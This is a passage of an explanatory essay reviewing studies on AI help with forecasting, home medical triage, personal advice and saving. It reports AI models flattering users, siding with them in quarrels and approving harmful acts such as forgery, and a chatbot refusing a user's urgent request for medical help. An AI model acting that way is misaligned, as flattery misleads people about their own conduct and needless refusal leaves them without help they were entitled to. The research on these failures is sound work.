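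That beat older methods, but it is less informative for an individual than it sounds. Suppose that 15 in 1,000 people of that age die within four years, and that the model is right 78% of the time both for those who die and for those who live. It would flag about 12 of the 15 who die and about 217 who survive, so only about one in twenty flagged people would die. An insurer could use such a forecast, but a flagged forty-year-old would learn only that their risk was 5% instead of 1.5%.

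### From forecasts to decisions

AI systems can also help people make their own forecasts. In a randomised trial of 991 people, published as *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues let some participants consult GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, while answering six forecasting questions. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. Access to GPT-4 Turbo made participants' forecasts 24–28% more accurate than the control group's.

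In the trial, the researchers instructed one version of the assistant to reason like a superforecaster and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Both versions helped by similar amounts, though with one odd question removed, the careful version helped more, by 41% to 29%. Still, much of the benefit apparently came from having a capable assistant to think with, even one that reasoned badly. Harford worries that people who simply ask for the answer will lose this benefit. He mentions research by Tetlock and others in which taking part in forecasting tournaments made people less politically polarised.

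A better forecast leads to a better decision only if it moves the probability past the point where someone would choose differently. A couple who would book a removal van at any chance above 55% will book it whether the forecast is 60% or 70%.

Some forecasts change what people do. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Fiona Burlig and colleagues gave farmers in a random selection of 250 Indian villages an early forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who learned that it would come later than expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on seed and other inputs. Forecasts of illness seem to have much less effect. Gareth Hollands and colleagues reviewed 18 studies in 2016 in which people learned their genetic risk of a disease, and found no clear effect on smoking, diet or exercise. The farmers had to decide how much to plant anyway, and the forecast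 bore directly on that choice. A smoker who learns of a raised risk of lung cancer has one more reason to quit, but already had reasons and hadn't managed to.

Alexander had been arguing that people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters. He then asked two of them about the chances of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his own movement was funding heavily. They gave 1% and 2.2%, and he decided that the question was probably outside what they were good at. He may well be right, since the benchmarks provide little evidence about forecasts of long-term and unusual events, but people can nearly always find a reason like this to reject an answer they dislike.

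De Neufville thinks the harder problem is that people can seldom decide what to do from a single probability. A man who hears that his marriage has a 40% chance of lasting wants to know what would raise it. He needs a conditional forecast, such as how likely the marriage would be to last if the couple moved closer to her parents. The forecast also has to be causal, because couples who move near family may stay together longer because they already got on well with their families. In that case, moving wouldn't help a couple who don't.

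Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts in about late 2025, and that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind superforecasters. Causal forecasts are harder to grade because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens differently. Nobody can replay a marriage this way, so even if a system did well in the game, people would have to decide whether to trust it in ordinary life without that check.

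Forecasts of people's lives fail the first of the five conditions because the available data usually don't contain the answer. AI systems now forecast public events about as well as anyone, and there the help more often fails at the third condition, because the person has the forecast but does what they were already going to do.

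## Medical symptoms at home: a right answer that does not reach the user

A doctor who hears a good description of a stomach ache can often say whether the patient needs to go to hospital that night. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the doctors' diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the one they finally accepted. LLMs, the large language models behind chatbots, contain a great deal of medical knowledge, so they ought to be able to help with such questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

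### The Oxford trial

In August 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, began testing whether this helps. They gave 1,298 British adults one or two each of ten invented medical scenarios (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Nature Medicine, 2026). Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and naming any condition on the list counted as correct.

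The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it replies. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

In one scenario, the participant is a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. His neck is stiff and light bothers him. Neither he nor his family has any long-term illnesses. He needs emergency care. The doctors' list of possible causes included meningitis, cluster headache and subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours.

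Two participants described this headache to GPT-4o in very similar words. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is the classic sign of a bleed. A doctor would have asked the first person how quickly the headache came on.

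When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group, who had a search engine, chose the right course of action about as often but did better at naming a condition, the task the models had done best alone. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which works out to roughly 45% of answers.

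Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, warned in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a model about symptoms "can be dangerous". Her warning is fair, but the control group chose the wrong course of action about as often as the chatbot users, so the trial doesn't show that chatbots are more dangerous than what people did before.

### Where the answers got lost

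In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67% with Llama 3 and 73% with Command R+. On average, this was about 26 percentage points lower than when the models were given the full scenario, because they had only a conversation to work from. The share of participants who named a relevant condition in their final answer was at least 34 points lower still.

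Part of the first loss occurred because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations. In 16 of them, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Someone with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people mainly asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the replies. One person apparently held back symptoms on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against them.

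The models rarely made up for this by asking questions. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) rated twelve of the longest conversations on a scale designed for selecting medical students. The models were nearly always polite, but they organised the conversations poorly and seldom asked targeted questions.

In one of these conversations, the participant was playing a 26-year-old new mother. She wrote that she needed urgent medical help, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. When she tried again, it suggested booking an appointment. She then said she was always exhausted and got out of breath after slight effort, and the chatbot mentioned angina and heart attack. She added that she had almost fainted and that a friend thought she looked pale and irritable and suspected postnatal depression. She asked what it could be and where she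 should go. The chatbot listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar, and told her to see a doctor. When she asked whether it was urgent, the chatbot said that depended on her symptoms and medical history, and suggested her usual provider or an urgent care clinic.

The chatbot listed anaemia, which fits a pale, breathless woman who has recently given birth. But it didn't indicate that anaemia was more likely than heat exhaustion, and it never asked about the birth, any bleeding or how long she had felt this way.

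A list like that also helps explain the second loss. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. When asked to justify the choice, one participant wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

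By contrast, participants overall chose the right course of action 43% of the time, about 13 points below the models alone, but the models alone were nearly 44 points below a perfect score. The doctors had agreed on every answer from the same text, so better reasoning should close most of that 44-point gap. The models' own errors get less attention than the failed conversations, although the choice of action determines whether someone with a brain haemorrhage goes to hospital.

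Better reasoning might not have helped the users more, though. Working alone, GPT-4o chose the right course of action in 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%. Despite this 16-point gap, neither model's users differed detectably from the control group.

### Why the usual tests missed the problem

Developers commonly test medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models usually scored above the approximate pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Exam questions include the relevant facts in medical language and offer a few answers to choose from, so they don't test whether the model would ask for a missing fact or whether a frightened person would understand its reply.

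The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient and told it to use simple language and to have no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores on a scenario did not predict how real people did on it. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. A model told to play an ignorant patient probably still mentions the symptoms that matter, and it reads a long reply to the end.

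### Systems that ask first

The three models in the trial are now more than two years old. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested newer ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote four cases that open with a vague, misspelled message and become more worrying later. In one, a patient who thinks he has food poisoning later mentions that he has diabetes, has skipped his insulin and is breathing strangely. Together, these details suggest ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency.

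In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. For the supposed food poisoning, one model suggested toast, rice and bananas, and none of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication. The researchers then added a short instruction to ask the most urgent questions before giving advice. Early home-care advice fell from 9 conversations to 0, and the models asked at least three useful questions every time. But only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. The study had only four cases, and its patients followed scripts or were simulated, so it demonstrates the effect more than it measures it.

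Google's AMIE is designed to lead the conversation. It collects the main complaint, asks questions that help distinguish between the diagnoses it is considering, and summarises the case for the patient to correct before suggesting what might be wrong. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a version built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which interviewed 100 real patients before urgent-care appointments in Boston between April and November 2025. The final diagnosis in the patient's records eight weeks later was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly overall as the doctors', although the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

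These results are encouraging about the first loss because they suggest a 2025 system could get enough information from ordinary people. They may be somewhat inflated, since the doctors received AMIE's list before making their own diagnoses. The study also had no control group, and clinic staff had already excluded emergencies. All the patients were already going to see a doctor, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would have helped them decide to see one.

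Patients don't seem to mind being questioned. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version trained to ask for context. The 130 participants, who asked about their own health, rated the questioning version as more helpful and relevant, but the researchers didn't check whether participants made better decisions with it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of 2,069 patients who saw a specialist, some of them after a chatbot had taken their history. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot by themselves, and having staff help them use it made no difference. A doctor made the decision in that trial too.

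It is therefore still unclear whether the gap between models and their users has shrunk. A direct test would have ordinary people use a current system that asks questions, then score what they decide to do. A registry entry for a Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but the trial's results don't appear to have been published.

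Newer systems still make mistakes of their own. Hua and colleagues describe a 2026 evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, recommended care within a day or two instead of a trip to the emergency department in more than half of emergencies. In borderline cases, it tended to recommend less urgent care when the description said friends or relatives had played down the symptoms.

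### Doctors with a model to consult

Early trials of AI assistance for doctors were disappointing, even though doctors know which symptoms matter and so should find a model's advice easier to use. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews the later evidence. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a second trial, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

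Recent results are better. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its assessment before or after making their own. Doctors with AI still did no better than the AI alone, as is the case for people paired with recent chess engines. A meta-analysis from the same year found that doctors with a model outperform doctors without one on average, though the size of the benefit varies widely and many of the studies have a high risk of bias.

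Written test cases don't show whether patients get better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and treat many patients without a doctor, worked with or without an AI tool that checked their notes and raised alerts. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured the AI, but it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

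The AI tool improved the officers' notes, and experts more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But the officers often ignored its most serious alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated about 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified 72% of the time.

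A language model helped far more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students. Students with the model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model ranked it first, and none without the model did. The model helped by suggesting diagnoses that the students could understand but didn't know enough to think of themselves.

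### Was insight the bottleneck?

In the Oxford trial, the models nearly always recognised a relevant condition when they had the full scenario, but people using them did no better than people searching the web. One interpretation is that the models already had enough insight, and that a superintelligence answering the same vague messages from users would help only a little more.

The other reading is that drawing out facts from a user and explaining an answer are themselves skills, which a more capable system would have. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) agrees that "the deficit is not knowledge", and attributes it to how developers train models. Models learn to continue text, which gives them little practice at noticing what is missing. But Hua and colleagues changed much of this behaviour with a few lines of instruction, so the models could already ask more questions than they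 usually did. Knowing which question to ask is harder because it depends on medical reasoning. For example, someone who suspects a brain haemorrhage asks how quickly the headache began.

The second reading therefore seems more convincing for the first loss, where AMIE's interviews are evidence of progress, than for the second. A system that named one likely condition and one place to go would probably lose fewer people than a list of four, but nobody has shown this in a trial like Oxford's. The Kenyan officers had medical training and received mostly sound advice, but usually didn't follow it fully. Participants in the Oxford trial were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Someone with a real headache knows how suddenly it started and has a stronger reason to read the reply, but may be too ill or frightened to type much.

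In the Oxford trial, the second of the five conditions failed because people didn't give the models enough information and couldn't pick out the right answer from the replies. The first condition also failed in nearly half of cases when the question was where to go for care, because the models got it wrong even with all the facts. In the Kenyan clinics, the third condition failed.

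## Personal advice on health, careers and relationships

Many people now ask AI systems what to do about their own lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations that different users had with the company's chatbot, Claude, in March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, or 6%, users asked what they personally should do, such as whether to take a job or how to talk to a crush. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The habit looks more common when measured by people instead of conversations. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said they had asked an AI system for relationship advice.

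Some users told Claude they were asking it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. A merely competent adviser could be a large improvement for them.

### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, tested whether personal advice from AI helps. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 British adults, broadly representative of the population, in July 2025. Each participant picked health, careers or relationships, answered 16 questions about it and then talked to GPT-4o (May 2024 version) for 20 minutes. They filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the last round.

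The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. Eight received advice, one group for each combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details and survey answers. The ninth, a control group, talked to the same model about a hobby or interest.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed its suggestions about hobbies. People with serious problems were nearly as willing as the rest to follow the advice, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had done so. These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. Still, the result is very different from that of the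 Oxford symptom trial, where much of the advice never got across.

Following the advice didn't leave people measurably better off. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. Straight after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, which is unsurprising, since discussing a personal problem is less cheerful than discussing a hobby. Two to three weeks later, the gap was 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, and well-being in both groups was roughly where it had started.

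People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the same was true in the hobby group, where the difference was if anything larger. This is probably because people who are ready to change something both act on suggestions and start to feel better.

The trial found no sign of lasting harm either. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. A filter checked every message before it reached the participant. Without it, 22 people would have seen potentially harmful advice.

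### Why the advice made no difference

One possible explanation is that the advice was too generic. When the model was given personal details, the share of people who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%, and their well-being at follow-up was 0.05 higher than that of people who got unpersonalised advice. But compared with the hobby group, the benefit was almost zero.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested personalisation over a longer period in *Tailored to you*. For 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationship issues such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained friendship. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long survey, and a third received no information about the user. People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't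 make them feel closer to the chatbot or find it more useful. On the first day, they were less inclined to take advice from the personalised versions, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous that a chatbot they had just met already had a lot of information about them.

Akbulut and colleagues didn't measure well-being, so their trial can't show whether the advice itself got better. In both trials, the model had only what people chose to share in a survey or a short chat. An old friend knows far more about a person, including things that person would never think to mention. A modest amount of personal information doesn't seem to be enough, but a large amount might be.

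The model's age is a less convincing explanation. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. Raters with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, compared the forum's most popular answers with answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 without knowing which was which. They preferred both models' answers to the human ones, and rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. So GPT-4o's advice probably wasn't bad by ordinary standards, and newer models don't automatically give better advice. But the raters judged how good the advice looked, and nobody knows whether it worked. Much stronger models have also appeared since GPT-5, and they haven't been through a trial like the institute's.

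The measure may also have been too broad. Scores like the one Luettgau and colleagues used usually have a standard deviation of about one. Suppose the advice solved a serious problem for one person in fifteen and raised that person's score by half a standard deviation. The group's average would rise by about 0.03, which is within the range of plausible effects given the trial's results. If the advice had helped one person in five that much, the average would have risen by 0.1, and the trial would almost certainly have detected it. The result therefore rules out large benefits for many people, but not for a few.

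The researchers also asked, more narrowly, whether the advice people followed had made them feel better. The advice groups and the hobby group gave similar answers. This makes it less likely that the broad score missed a benefit, but feeling better isn't the same as solving the problem. For example, someone who has finally told their father they won't take over the family business may feel terrible for a month.

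The remaining explanation is that advice can't solve some problems, or at least not within three weeks. A nurse who is exhausted because her ward is short of staff can follow the advice to speak to her manager and still have the same shifts. This seems the most plausible explanation for much of the result, but the trial offers no direct evidence for it, because nobody asked participants whether their problem had gone away. Researchers in a future trial should ask that, and wait long enough for a new job or a difficult conversation to have an effect.

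### An app that did find gains

Twenty minutes is also a very short time, and longer use may help more. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week trial in autumn 2024 with 486 students at three American colleges. Half got an app called Flourish, in which users say how they are feeling, discuss it with a chatbot named Sunnie and then get a suggestion for a small activity, such as paying someone a compliment, writing down three good things or going for a walk. The other half went on a waiting list. Students with the app were asked to use it twice a week, and on average they used it on three or four days.

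By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 63rd percentile. Students with the app also did slightly better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, stress or students' confidence in their academic ability.

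There are reasons to be cautious about these gains. The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, and most of the positive results only just reached statistical significance. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it. More importantly, students on the waiting list got nothing, whereas the hobby group in the British trial got a friendly conversation. If a pleasant chat about almost anything cheers people up for a while, students using the app would do better than those on the waiting list even if its advice were useless.

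If the gains are real, they probably came from the app prompting students to act on a particular day and rewarding them with badges for keeping it up. Few students learn anything from the advice itself, such as the suggestion that they compliment a friend.

### Less certain about a career

Talking to an AI system can also leave people less settled than thinking alone would. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) examined a randomised trial that ran twice in 2025, first with students and then with a national sample of young Americans. Over four days, participants chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy, planned three steps and imagined their future selves. Some did this in conversation with GPT-4o, and the others answered nearly the same questions in an ordinary survey form.

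Daily surveys suggested that both versions helped. But in the larger, national run, which 224 people completed, those who had talked to GPT-4o ended up less committed to their career plans, and more doubtful about them, than those who had used the form. They also had a weaker sense of purpose and meaning. They were more flexible about careers, though, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of options. All the differences were small.

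This isn't obviously a harm. The participants were about 25 on average, and someone about to borrow heavily for a law degree they don't want would benefit from some doubt. Nobody followed the participants for long enough to see who ended up in a better job. But the programme was supposed to help people settle on a plan, and the conversation did worse at that than a form that costs almost nothing. The weaker sense of purpose also counts against the conversation.

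Doubt is useful when it follows a good objection, but GPT-4o hardly ever raised one. Although the designers had told it to ask gently challenging questions, Nepal and colleagues found a challenge in only 1.2% of its turns. More than half of the participants finished all four days without being challenged once.

The model did press people to decide. One participant had to choose between asking people for advice and applying widely for jobs, and answered that a combination would be best. The model praised the answer, then asked which of the two felt right. The form showed each question once and accepted any answer. The participants whom the model pressed most often had the most doubts at the end. The pressure may have unsettled them, but the model repeated its question when people hesitated, so their doubts may equally have caused the pressure.

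The designers had also told the model not to be overly agreeable, but it still expressed approval in 52% of its turns, or about a third excluding brief openers such as "Great".

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

In the career conversations, this approval had no detectable link to how people fared. Sycophancy could do more damage when someone asks for advice about a quarrel, because the other person isn't there to object.

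Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models approved of behaviour they shouldn't have. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, had to choose between two verdicts. Random guessing would therefore also have sided with the poster about half the time. The result shows poor judgement, but establishing flattery would require a comparison with posts where the poster was right.

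Two other tests provide better evidence of flattery. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than people did. In the other test, the models responded to 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They openly approved in roughly one reply in ten, or 47% of the replies that took a clear side, which most did not. The overall rate is much less alarming than the 47%, but it is still too high for acts such as forgery.

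Cheng and colleagues then tested how approval affects people. They asked 800 Americans to discuss a real quarrel from their past with GPT-4o. For half of them, the model had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and for the other half as unreasonable and unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who got the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did. They were also half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

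The effect was larger, at 21–28%, in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. When they then wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one. Telling people that the reply came from an AI system did not change its effect.

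These experiments had no neutral version, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism, which can make people apologise even when they did nothing wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral model, which set out several points of view without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering model made them no more likely to blame the other person, and no worse at seeing the other side, than one with the neutral model. That suggests criticism may account for much of the earlier result. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often take a neutral reply as approval, so the two models may have had much the same effect.

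Flattery may do more harm over time. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. Those with the flattering version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people as before. The researchers attribute this to the chatbot making people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, so that friends and family seemed less impressive. If that's right, an honest adviser that listened extremely well could have the same effect.

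### Why flattery persists

Developers train chatbots partly by having raters compare possible replies, then making the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In the quarrel experiments, people rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more inclined to use the model again. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging versions to try, 54.6% chose the flattering one, often because it seemed to understand them best. A company that trains on such preferences will get a more flattering model even if nobody there wants one. Users can't easily correct for this, because many described the approving model as objective or fair.

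A developer can also lose some goodwill by reducing flattery. Raters in the study by Kumar and colleagues found GPT-5 slightly less sycophantic than GPT-4o but liked its advice less. After GPT-5's launch, many users publicly asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o.

Developers can probably reduce sycophancy by changing what they reward models for. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people wanted personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users argued. The company wrote artificial conversations that put the model under this kind of pressure, and had another copy of Claude grade the replies against written principles. In tests on relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7, released in spring 2026, was sycophantic half as often as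 its predecessor.

In one of these conversations, a user asked whether their text messages sounded anxious and clingy. An older Claude model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 answered that the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

The test was hard because the new model had to continue real conversations in which earlier models had already given in. But a Claude model did the grading, and Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training. No one has shown that people who consult a less flattering model are more likely to make up with their partners.

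Personal advice mostly fails the fourth of the five conditions. Most people said they had followed it, unlike much advice about saving money, but doing so didn't measurably improve their lives. In quarrels, advice often fails the first condition too, because even a frank adviser has heard only one side.

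## Saving, exercise and study: known remedies that people do not follow

Most adults know they should save part of their pay and exercise regularly, and most students know they should practise before an exam. These remedies usually work for people who follow them, unlike much of the advice in the British trial. The usual problem is follow-through, or doing what one has already decided or been advised to do.

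### How often intentions fail

Psychologists measure the gap between intention and behaviour by asking people whether they intend to do something and checking later whether they did. The best estimates are for exercise. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, which pooled earlier studies in 2013, found that 48% of people who intended to get the recommended amount of exercise didn't. Newer pooled data on 29,600 people put the figure at 47.6%. Only about 4% of people exercised enough without having intended to, so an intention seems nearly necessary but is often not enough.

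Strengthening people's intentions changes their behaviour by a smaller amount. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had raised intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, and found that behaviour changed by only 0.36. Later pooled experiments on exercise raised intentions by 0.45 and exercise by 0.15. An adviser that only persuades people therefore loses perhaps half to two-thirds of its effect between intention and behaviour.

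The real gap may be larger, because people often report their own behaviour and may exaggerate. The three-quarters in the British trial who said they had followed GPT-4o's advice may have done so too. The gap may be smaller for saving, since people only have to set up a monthly transfer once.

### A lifetime of financial advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) worked out what would happen to people who followed an AI system's financial advice all their lives. They asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a chatbot, one describing their finances and two asking how much to spend and how to invest. They then simulated 1,000 people who start at age 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. For each year of each simulated life, a program picked messages written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, replaced the figures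 with the simulated person's own, and sent them to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the reply into dollar amounts. The simulation then drew that year's job changes, pay and investment returns at random.

In one example, a 26-year-old earning $68,810, with $24,380 saved, wanted to go out more without sacrificing those savings. GPT-5.2 suggested keeping three to six months' expenses in cash, investing 15–25% of pay automatically and moving $300–600 a month into an account called "FUN". The second model converted this advice into about $44,000 of spending and $18,000 of saving for the year.

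Standard economic models recommend building a reserve, owning a broad mix of shares and moving towards safer investments with age. GPT-5.2 gave the same advice. Almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 by age 30, and many retired with more than $1 million. By contrast, *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that about 40% of the people who wrote the messages had less than $10,000 and a third owned no shares.

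The comparison exaggerates what advice could do. The simulated people followed every recommendation exactly for decades and couldn't borrow, so none of them had credit card debt. When Choukhmane and colleagues applied one year of advice to the respondents' actual finances, the share owning any stocks rose by only 5–10 percentage points.

GPT-5.2's advice was also worse on specific decisions. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, it told them to cut their spending by about half too, even though they had savings for this situation. It rarely told people to rebalance their investments after share prices moved. For retirees, more than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule of thumb that leaves people spending less than they could afford.

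GPT-5.2 also recommended a great deal of saving. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the value of enjoyment next year relative to the same enjoyment now, which is normally a little below 1. GPT-5.2's advice fitted a factor of 1.034, as if people valued next year's enjoyment more than this year's. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that high targets might partly make up for people's tendency to fall short of them. If so, a savings target that is too high in theory could suit someone who will save only half of it.

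A newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave very similar advice, with a factor of 1.032. The advice improved more when the researchers wrote a better question themselves, with full financial details and instructions to plan over a lifetime. GPT-5.2's factor then fell to 0.99 and its advice after a job loss improved, though it still seldom recommended rebalancing. Advice on the main principles of saving was probably already close to as good as it could get, and the remaining errors depended partly on what people asked.

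### Why people don't save

Choukhmane and colleagues measured the effect of following advice, not the effect of receiving it. People with little money saved may not know what to do, may not want to do it or may not be able to afford it. Advice mainly helps those who don't know what to do.

Some people do lack knowledge. A worker may not realise that her employer will match her pension contributions, and one sentence from a chatbot could be worth thousands of dollars to her. Another worker knows about the match but would rather spend the money while his children are young. That isn't obviously a mistake, and a wiser adviser might agree with him.

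For people on low incomes, the main obstacle is often a lack of money. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* gives a typical message from the survey, which asks where to invest $50 and then $25 a month. At a return of 5% a year, those contributions would grow to about $38,000 in 40 years. A better fund would help a little, but no investment advice that avoids wild risks will turn $25 a month into a comfortable retirement. GPT-5.2 seems to have taken people's lack of money into account, since it recommended a savings rate about 10 percentage points lower when they mentioned financial hardship.

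Many people want to save and can afford to, but never get round to it. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea compared employees of a large American company before and after it began enrolling new staff in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 49% among those who had to sign up and 86% among those enrolled automatically. Pay and the plan were much the same for both groups, so many of the people who hadn't signed up could apparently afford to save and didn't object to it. But most of those enrolled automatically also stayed at the low default contribution, which suggests that inertia can also keep people saving too little.

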